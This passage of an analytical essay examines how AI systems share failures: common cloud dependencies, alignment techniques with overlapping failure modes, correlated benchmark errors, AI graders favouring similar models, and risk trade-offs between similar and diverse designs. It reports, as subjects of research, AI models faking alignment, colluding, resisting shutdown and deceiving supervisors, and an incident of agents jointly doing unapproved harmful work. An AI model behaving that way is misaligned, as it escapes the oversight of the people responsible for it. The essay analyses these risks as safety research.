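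Millward (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google, Verizon and Cloudflare among the companies with the largest cloud and network outages, and says that such outages disrupt access to AI tools. Paying for a second AI model gives a firm little protection against these outages if it reaches both models through the same cloud company.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) noted that outages are common but all three services going down at once is unusual. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that some of Grok's services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".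 Anthropic attributed Claude's problems to an infrastructure issue, and OpenAI reported a routing error that had kept some users out of ChatGPT for about half an hour.

The Memphis outage is a documented case of one company's data-centre failure affecting other companies that depended on it, but it does not prove that one cause brought down all three services. Xinhua reports that no public information had confirmed a common cause, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or was caused by an unseen shared dependency. If each service independently had trouble on one morning in ten, all three would have trouble on the same morning by chance about once every three years.

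A customer who had contracts with all three companies could still have lost access to all of them that morning. To judge in advance how much protection the three contracts gave, the customer would have needed to know where each company ran its models and which other companies it relied on. Outsiders often cannot find this out.

### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

Shared weaknesses also matter for the methods developers use to make AI systems safe. Many researchers favour defence in depth, using several protections so that if one fails, the others still work. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that the value of this approach depends on how far the protections fail in the same conditions.

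Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as people intend:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those ratings with an AI's judgements, guided by written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
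- In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among AI helpers, and developers then train a stronger AI on the results.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions, with explicit uncertainty, without pursuing goals of its own.

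They check each technique against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which it has a non-negligible chance of failing. Their table gives these results:

| Failure mode | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
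| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | – |

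In this table, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same weaknesses, and RLHF shares all of them except vulnerability to collusion. All three are relatively cheap and fit the usual way of building language models, in which developers train a model on a large body of text and then adjust its behaviour. Because their weaknesses overlap so much, using all three would add less protection than using three methods with different weaknesses.

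Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the only failure mode that clearly threatens both is dangerous generalisation from alignment training. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general-purpose model.

Scientist AI differs most from the techniques that are easy to adopt. It has no alignment training that could generalise badly, and Dung and Mai argue that a system without goals would have no reason to deceive anyone. Its main weakness is that it would probably be much less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. Scientist AI would still use neural networks, but its developers would train them differently from the start, so a method can have different weaknesses and still rely on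 deep learning.

Dung and Mai's discussion is in places less favourable than their table. They say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and they count extreme capabilities as a failure mode of Scientist AI because even a system without goals could manipulate people or give dangerous help to someone misusing it.

Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory and highly uncertain. They chose a sample of techniques and failure modes and reasoned about each pair without running experiments. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the table roughly shows where θ is above zero, but not how large it is or how often those conditions will occur. Two techniques with the same failure mode might still fail on different occasions. Proposals that nobody has built at full scale may also seem to have fewer weaknesses because nobody has had the chance to find them.

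Dung and Mai also recommend holding some alignment methods in reserve for when conditions change. If models trained in the current way began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely. A reserve also makes sense for techniques that are hard to combine, such as debate or iterated amplification with RLHF. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behaviour together, whereas developers can add RLHF after a model has most of its abilities.

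A reserve method helps only if someone has paid to keep it usable and people notice the problem in time to switch. Developers might have enough warning if a model openly resisted shutdown. But they would have no reason to switch if a model successfully pretended to be aligned, so any protection would have to be in place before anyone knew it was needed.

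## How often AI models make the same mistakes

Two AI models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) asked five chatbots what a deposit of 50,000 dollars would be worth after 18 months at 5 per cent interest, compounded weekly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 gave the correct answer, 53,892.27 dollars. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 each gave a different wrong figure. Anyone who compared two of those three would have seen that at least one was wrong, but if all three had given the same wrong figure, their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

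Researchers therefore measure how often models fail on the same questions, and also how often they then give the same wrong answer.

### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two leaderboards, which publicly rank models by test score. The data included 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm.

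Kim and colleagues compared each pair of models only on the questions that both got wrong, so that two accurate models wouldn't seem alike just because both are usually right. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The real pairs did so 60 per cent of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

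Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unconnected test-takers would agree more often than random guessers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores this. This omission affects what we can infer from the figure about why models agree, but not what it means for insurance, because two models that make the same mistake don't protect anyone from it, whatever the cause.

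To find out which pairs agree most, Kim and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Their estimates imply these rates of agreement on shared errors:

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 46% | 62% |
| Different companies, same base architecture, average accuracy | 47% | – |
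| Different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 45% | 74% |

On Helm, which includes many commercial models, how often two models agreed on their errors depended far more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Two highly accurate models from rival companies agreed on their errors more often than two average models from the same company.

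The regression left much of the variation unexplained, and some pairs of models made similar mistakes for no apparent reason. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who paid for both would have had almost no protection against wrong answers, and could have found this out only by testing them.

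Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each used the ratings to interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used different models, about 20 per cent got none, which is what five or six independent firms would produce. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, the figure would have been 75 per cent. Using different models therefore greatly reduced shared rejections, but much less than independent choices would have. Some of the shared rejections were presumably correct, since every firm should reject a poor candidate.

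Accuracy mattered as well as diversity in the hiring simulation. Among the arrangements that used AI models, the simulated firms hired the best applicants when each used a different company's latest model. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but they were also more accurate.

### Similar mistakes among more capable models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same link between accuracy and similarity with a different measure. They start from how often two models agree and subtract the agreement expected by chance. This correction is large for accurate models, since two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. On the resulting scale, 0 means two models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always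 agree. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and this held in all 14 subjects of one of their two tests. Both studies used results from Hugging Face's leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent. Most of the models studied date from 2024 or earlier.

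Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so question difficulty did not explain the trend. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because developers used similar sets of example instructions and answers.

They also made a small test of whether a different architecture reduces similarity. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which relate each word to the earlier words in a text. Mamba is an alternative design that keeps a running summary of what it has read. Goel and colleagues compared a Mamba model and a transformer from the same family, Falcon3, with transformers from two other companies:

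| Pair of instruction-trained models | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral | 0.06 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. But their figures give some support to the opposite view, because the Mamba model had less than half as much in common with the other companies' models as the Falcon3 transformer did. One small Mamba model is too little evidence to settle the question. Mamba is also a kind of deep learning, so the comparison tested variety only within one paradigm.

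Similarity matters especially when one AI system checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Every grader gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. A company that uses one provider's model to review the work of another provider's model will tend to miss the errors the two models share.

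### How many independent models the correlations are worth

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. A forecast's error is its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the effective-number formula for portfolios, the three models were worth

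3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.18

independent ones. With that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than 1.3. The models might have seen some outcomes during training, but the correlation was 0.78 when Spiro excluded the questions where this seemed likely.

The figure probably exaggerates how far the models share a flaw. If an event really has a 70 per cent chance of happening but doesn't happen, every good forecaster will be wrong by about 0.7 in the same direction. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other forecasts. Even so, the models shared some avoidable error. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model.

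Spiro also found that before the release of ChatGPT, Metaculus users tended to err in the same subject areas as the models later did. The correlation was 0.87, though across only five subject areas. The similarity suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing, in which case a new provider that trained on the same writing would probably learn them too.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old, and tests of newer models have found lower correlations, though on different tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs; if their errors had been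 independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. On two further sets of questions, the best single model was right more often than the majority vote.

Kohli attributes little of the shared error to difficult items, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item. Some items may be easy for people and hard for language models, and Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of why hard cases produce joint failures depends on how hard an input is for the systems themselves. Kohli also treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, which is debatable where the sentences are ambiguous.

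*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a test in which six frontier models, the most capable available, picked the better of two answers. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.44. The correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so mixing providers did not make errors less correlated than using Gemini models alone.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested some of the newest models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a group of 15 models, the mean correlation between models' errors was 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.38 on a harder test. On the mixture, the correlation was only slightly lower between models from different providers (0.46) than between models from the same provider (0.53).

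The chatbots' failures also partly overlapped in the calculation test that included the deposit question. Herambourg and colleagues gave the five chatbots 500 everyday problems in subjects such as finance, health and physics. Each chatbot solved between 45 and 63 per cent, and the correlation between any two models' results was between 0.38 and 0.65. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the correct answers. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed in the last displayed digit.

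| Study | Task | Models | Mean correlation | Independent models that would do the same | Most that any number could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | Forecasts | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Picking the better answer | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Kohli | Relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Chen | Mixture of tests | 15 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
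| Chen | Harder test | 15 | 0.38 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Herambourg and colleagues | Calculations | 5 | 0.38 to 0.65 (range) | 1.4 to 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

If the correlation between models' errors is 0.4, adding a second model raises the effective number of independent models from 1 to 1.4, and all the models after it can add at most another 1.1. Fifteen models therefore provide hardly more diversification than six.

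Some pairs of models are much less alike than the average pair. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, pairs of one frontier model and one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, had a mean correlation of only 0.07. By the formula, one of each counts as 1.9 independent models, the same as all six frontier models together. But the formula assumes the models are equally accurate, and the open-weight ones were less accurate on this test.

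*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found large differences between pairs of models. Across 62 tasks, one group of models deviated in nearly the same places, with a mean correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.12. In Spiro's forecasts, the correlation between older versions of Claude and Gemini was 0.74. Two AI models can insure each other on one kind of task but not on another, as with the grass and the plantain in Israel.

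### When every model fails

Two groups of systems can have the same individual failure rates and the same average correlation between pairs, yet differ in how often all their systems fail together. Suppose that each of three systems fails half the time and that no two of them are correlated. If the failures are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. Now suppose instead that there are four equally likely outcomes: only the first system fails, only the second fails, only the third fails, or all three fail. Each system still fails half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three now fail together one time in four.

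Chen directly measured how often whole groups of AI models fail together. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted just over 2 per cent. Its predictions were accurate for pairs but fell further below the observed rate as the groups grew. A few problems seem to make every model fail at once, as a common cause would.

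Seventeen problems are not many, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent. Some of the failures may also come from the marking. Chen used software to match the models' answers to an answer key, so a faulty key or an unexpected format would make every model appear wrong. The best model scored only 83.6 per cent, well below what leading models had achieved on this test in 2025. But all 18 models tested also failed on the same 5 of 63 difficult programming problems, where running the code shows whether it works.

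When Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model got each question right, but without the choices, all the models got the same 10 wrong. In a large group, some model will often pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make shared failures look rarer than they would be in ordinary use.

A correct answer from one model also helps only if somebody can tell which model to trust. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing a model for each question. The best method achieved 9 per cent of the gain that perfect choices would have brought, and even that could have been due to chance. Disagreement between models about a difficult question is a warning, but it doesn't show which model is right.

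### Choosing models for their differences

The evidence so far concerns groups of models that researchers did not select to be different. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose models that fail differently without first testing them on the task. They cite Yachi and Loreau and the research on response diversity, and take from them the idea that only differences relevant to a given failure protect against it.

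Tieman and Markou hypothesize that models that construct text in similar ways also make similar mistakes. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. To compare two responses, they used compression software, like the kind that makes zip files, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. Two responses share many patterns if they take up much less space compressed together than separately. Length and the choice of characters also affect compression, so they repeated the calculation with the characters in each response shuffled and removed whatever the shuffled versions predicted. The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their text.

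They then checked whether pairs of models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated families of benchmarks. Their main statistic is a partial association, which shows how closely two things go together when others are held constant, here the similarity of the responses in meaning, each pair's average accuracy and the gap in accuracy between its members. The mean association was −0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.309 to −0.122.

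The association was negative on all ten families, so models that wrote more differently tended to have fewer mistakes in common. But the link is weak. Squaring −0.216 gives about 0.05, so the measure accounts for only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in how pairs rank. When Tieman and Markou measured similarity of meaning with two stronger methods, the association weakened to −0.13 and −0.11. It was −0.25 or stronger in a version that removed each model's general tendencies and kept only what was particular to a pair.

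To see whether this was useful in practice, they scored every possible set of five models, about half a million in all, and selected the 200 most diverse. They compared these with sets of similar accuracy. An answer counted only if at least three of the five models gave it:

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most diverse sets | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.2 |
| Comparable sets | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

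The diverse sets of models gave about 10% fewer wrong answers. Most of the questions they no longer got wrong were answered correctly, and the rest had no majority answer. When Tieman and Markou required four models to agree, the diverse sets answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they answered.

This is a modest benefit for choosing the best 200 sets out of half a million. Tieman and Markou suggest that this is partly because there was little diversity to choose from, since responses varied within a narrow range even across 20 providers. They suspect that developers have converged on similar data, designs and training methods. If so, better selection can bring only limited gains, and larger ones would require new models that differ more.

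Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, report a case in which a less typical model was especially valuable. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model specially trained for forecasting answer 113 Metaculus questions, and looked for the best combination of five forecasts. It used two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but excluding it lowered the score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two were nearly interchangeable.

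Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best of 101 combinations and to score it, so some of its advantage may be luck. They treat the ranking of the models as more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

Adding different models without regard to their quality can make results worse. Chen tested every group of three from 15 models and found that a majority vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member, by 10 percentage points on the harder test. Two weaker models can outvote a better one. When Chen combined models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. Similarly, in the portfolio example, an erratic asset steadied the total only when its share was small. A less capable alternative may be worth keeping as a reserve or for second opinions, even if giving it an equal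 vote would do harm.

### Models that learn from one another's output

Diversity may also affect how AI models change over time. Developers train models partly on text from the internet, and more and more of that text comes from earlier models. If a model learns only from its own output, it loses information in each round of training and cannot recover it, a process researchers call model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* describes an experiment on whether a group of models would slow this loss.

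The experimenters started with identical copies of a small language model and divided a fixed amount of text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them, so each model in a larger group had less to learn from. After training, each copy generated new text. The experimenters pooled and shuffled this output, divided it among the copies again and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round they measured how well the models predicted human text.

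The optimal number of models depended on how many rounds were considered. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds but then deteriorated quickly. Four models had the best average performance over ten rounds. Sixteen models began badly because each had so little text, but they improved over time. In a longer run of 20 rounds, the optimal number continued to rise. The sockeye populations with varied life histories followed a similar course.

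The advantage of diversity grew when the experimenters used a larger model with 350 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It also persisted when they replaced a tenth of the generated text with original human text in each round. But these models were thousands of times smaller than current commercial ones. AI companies can also filter their data and keep old human text, which would slow the decay even with one model. The models in the experiment shared one design but were trained on different parts of the same text. The result is therefore a reason to maintain several separately trained models, but it is not evidence for or against maintaining several paradigms.

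### From test questions to dangerous behaviour and other paradigms

Nearly all these studies measure whether models get answers right, but the failures people fear most are behaviours such as deceiving a supervisor or resisting shutdown. Two models could miss the same mathematics problems and still behave differently when an instruction conflicts with safety, because developers shape that behaviour partly through separate training. Models with few wrong answers in common could still share a safety training method, and with it a weakness like those in Dung and Mai's comparison. A high or low correlation between models' benchmark errors is therefore poor evidence of whether they would fail catastrophically together.

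Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents worked together on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few of them refused. They conclude that a population of nearly identical agents can fail together. The incident does not show whether agents from a different provider would have refused.

The studies also provide little evidence about diversity of paradigms, because almost all the models they tested are transformers trained on large amounts of text. The calculators in Herambourg and colleagues' test are a limited exception, as they are rule-based programs and do not make the arithmetical slips that language models make. Calculation and rounding errors accounted for about two-thirds of the chatbots' mistakes, so Herambourg and colleagues recommend that a language model interpret each problem and pass the arithmetic to a calculator.

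This combination would remove many errors, but it would not provide a backup, because the language model would still have to choose the formula and supply the numbers. Wrong formulas and assumptions caused about a quarter of the mistakes. Researchers would need a second system that can do the whole task to measure how often two paradigms fail together, and no such system exists for most of what people now ask of language models.

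## When more AI designs mean more danger

Reducing the mistakes that AI systems share protects people only from harms that require several systems to fail. A hospital with four AI systems loses AI service only if all four stop working. But a single failure is enough to cause a weakest-link harm. If one AI model gives a terrorist usable instructions for a biological weapon, it doesn't help that three other models refused.

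Much everyday harm falls between these extremes. If a country's doctors are split evenly among four AI systems and one system starts giving bad advice, about a quarter of patients get worse care. The harm then depends on the average performance of the four systems.

### One failure or four

Suppose again that each of four AI systems has a 0.1 chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, all four work with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so at least one fails with probability 0.34. A common cause changes this figure in the opposite direction from the chance of total failure:

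| How the four systems fail | All four fail | Average number that fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| With a common cause of probability 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| Always together | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The average stays the same because it depends only on how often each system fails. Correlation determines whether the systems fail separately or together. Higher correlation therefore weakens insurance against total failure but lowers weakest-link risk, the chance that at least one system fails.

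With two systems, A and B, the trade-off is exact:

P(at least one fails) = P(A fails) + P(B fails) − P(both fail)

If two systems' individual failure rates stay fixed, reducing the chance that both fail raises the chance that at least one fails by the same amount. With each rate at 0.1, the chance of at least one failure is 0.1 if the systems always fail together, 0.19 if they fail independently and 0.2 if they never fail together. Two methods with no hard cases in common, the best pair in Littlewood and Miller's model of joint failure, are therefore the worst pair when the aim is to avoid any failure.

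The same pair of systems can protect against one harm and add to another. Gothenburg's railway signals turned red whenever their two programs disagreed, so a wrong green light required both programs to fail, but either one could stop the trains by mistake. Using different programs made collisions less likely and needless delays more likely. How people connect AI systems also partly determines whether a failure is a weakest-link harm. One failure may be enough to cause harm if each system can act alone, but both have to fail if a second system must approve every action.

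Economists make a similar distinction about public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever pays for them. They had usually assumed that the community gets the sum of what its members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added the weakest-link rule, under which it gets only the smallest contribution, and the best-shot rule, under which it gets the largest. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates these rules with a city's defences. A wall may be only as good as its lowest point, but if a city has several walls, one inside another, its safety depends on the highest.

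Suppose each builder's wall has a random height between 0 and 1. With four builders, the highest wall averages 0.8, like the most productive of four species in Yachi and Loreau's model, and the lowest averages 0.2. With ten builders, the highest averages 0.91 and the lowest 0.09. Adding builders therefore helps a city protected by the highest of several walls, but harms a city whose single wall is only as good as its lowest section.

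Varian also considers the builders' incentives. Under the weakest-link rule, the builder with the least to gain from safety, relative to the cost of effort, determines how safe everyone is, because nobody gains by building higher than that person. Adding builders makes the city less safe if their costs differ, but has no effect if they are all identical. Making whoever fails pay for the damage does not generally produce the right amount of effort, so Varian recommends a minimum standard of care, with liability for anyone who falls below it. This suggests that a safety standard for all AI developers would reduce weakest-link harms more than extra effort by the most careful developer.

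Hirshleifer also found that voluntary contributions come closer to the ideal under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up. Someone who neglects their part of the wall wastes everyone else's work and loses their own protection too. An AI company has less incentive to do its part if most of the damage would fall on other people.

### Why similar designs could be safer

The similarity of leading companies' AI systems, which Danks and others regard as a weakness of the field, could reduce the risk of weakest-link harms, where one sufficiently dangerous system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If four companies build different systems instead of the same one, there are four designs that might be that dangerous rather than one.

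By this reasoning, a company with an unusual design can add more risk than a more advanced company whose system works like its rivals'. Suppose that three companies' systems always fail together, with probability 0.1. A fourth company with the same design would leave the chance of at least one failure at 0.1, but one whose system fails independently, with a probability of only 0.05, would raise it to 0.145. Secrecy can also add risk, because companies that stop publishing their methods may come to use increasingly different ones.

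Similar designs also let safety researchers concentrate their work. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside neural networks, can focus on transformers. If some companies used older kinds of neural network and others used symbolic programs, the same researchers would have to divide their time. Suppose all the available research would halve the failure rate of a single design, from 0.1 to 0.05. If that research were split equally among four designs, and each quarter of it cut a design's failure rate by the same proportion, each rate would fall only to about 0.084. If the four designs failed independently, the probability that at least one would fail would be about 0.30, six times the risk with one shared design. The gap would be smaller if some findings applied to all four.

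The protection from similarity depends on how similar the systems are. With the common cause in the table, the correlation between any two systems' failures is 0.47, close to the 0.46 that Chen found between models' errors on a mixture of tests. At that correlation, four systems have more than twice the weakest-link risk of one, and similarity achieves less than half of the possible reduction. The comparison is rough, because models that share test errors may not share dangerous behaviour.

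Similarity also makes the shared design more important. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues that if advanced AI systems are alike, whether the first one is aligned will largely determine whether later ones are. Developers would then have to align the first one correctly. A flaw shared by their alignment techniques could make them all fail at once.

When identical systems do fail, no working system remains. If one, two or three failures all cause the same damage, the figures in the table imply that four identical systems cause less expected damage than four independent ones as long as total failure is less than about 3.4 times as bad as partial failure. This favours identical systems for a true weakest-link harm, such as the release of a deadly virus, where one failure may already be as bad as four. Independent systems are the better choice for an essential service,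 since losing it entirely may be hundreds of times as bad as losing part of it.

### One project or several

Some people have proposed merging the Western companies that are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. The research organisation Forethought examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

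One objection to having several projects compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned, and nobody can tell them apart for certain before drawing. Each project adds a draw. If one misaligned system could cause a catastrophe that an aligned system could not prevent, people should draw as few balls as possible and inspect each one carefully. If they drew an aligned system, they could also have it do alignment research to improve the remaining balls before drawing again.

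The argument applies to systems that people build and run, so a design that exists only in research papers does not count as a draw. The draws may also be far from independent. If the companies use similar methods, a second project adds less risk than an independent draw would.

People who favour having several AI projects reply that one good project can help all the others. It could share an alignment method, publish convincing evidence that ordinary training produces dangerous goals, or prove that a safe product can compete. Sceptics doubt that companies would give valuable methods to their competitors. The evidence also might not persuade other companies to slow down voluntarily, and if a government had to stop them, control would again become more centralised.

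Forethought considers racing, concentrated power and security. Competing projects have a reason to neglect safety to finish first. But competition can also encourage them to examine one another's systems and offer customers safer products, and regulation could limit the worst effects of racing. Merging the US projects would not end the race with China. It might give the United States a larger lead and more time to pause later, or it might prompt China to merge its own projects and speed up.

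Security depends partly on the least secure project, because a thief needs to steal only one copy of a dangerous model. If a single project has a 50 per cent chance of having its model stolen, and three smaller projects each have an independent 33 per cent chance, the chance of at least one theft among the three is 70 per cent. Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from. But a single project would also be a more attractive target, and a government could provide or require strong security for several projects.

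Forethought prefers several projects mainly because a single one would concentrate power. A single project would have no rival with the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and little commercial pressure to sell its best systems. It would also work more closely with the government, which could make a coup easier. Rules could require it to share access and accept outside checks, but a powerful project might later ignore them. Forethought's best guess is that merging projects would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain about this. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, and says that greater risks from AI takeover or from the spread of dangerous technology could reverse its conclusion.

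This argument is about the number of providers, which could all use the same paradigm. Five companies using one design could check one another's power while adding fewer independent chances of a dangerous failure than five companies with different designs.

### How competition changes each project's risk

The calculations so far kept each system's failure rate fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how that rate might change with the number of teams, *n*, racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

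A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams dislike losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. Its cost is the extra risk in the races it would have won anyway, ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

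*s* = μ/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams, or 0 if μ is at least *en*. If μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of only 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

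| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, reducing enmity and favouring technologies in which recklessness brings little advantage. The last recommendation supports choosing a paradigm carefully, but does not support keeping many.

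This is a simple model of a winner-takes-all race, and its percentages are not forecasts. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so more teams add risk only by making the winner less careful. If several teams finish and use their systems, the number of systems also matters. Four independent systems that each fail with probability 0.1 have a 0.34 chance of at least one failure. If racing raised each system's failure rate to 0.15, that chance would be 0.48. If competition over safety halved each rate to 0.05, the chance would be 0.19, still nearly twice that of a single project with a failure rate of 0.1. To match that single project, each of the four would need a failure rate of about 0.026.

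### When one mistaken decision is enough

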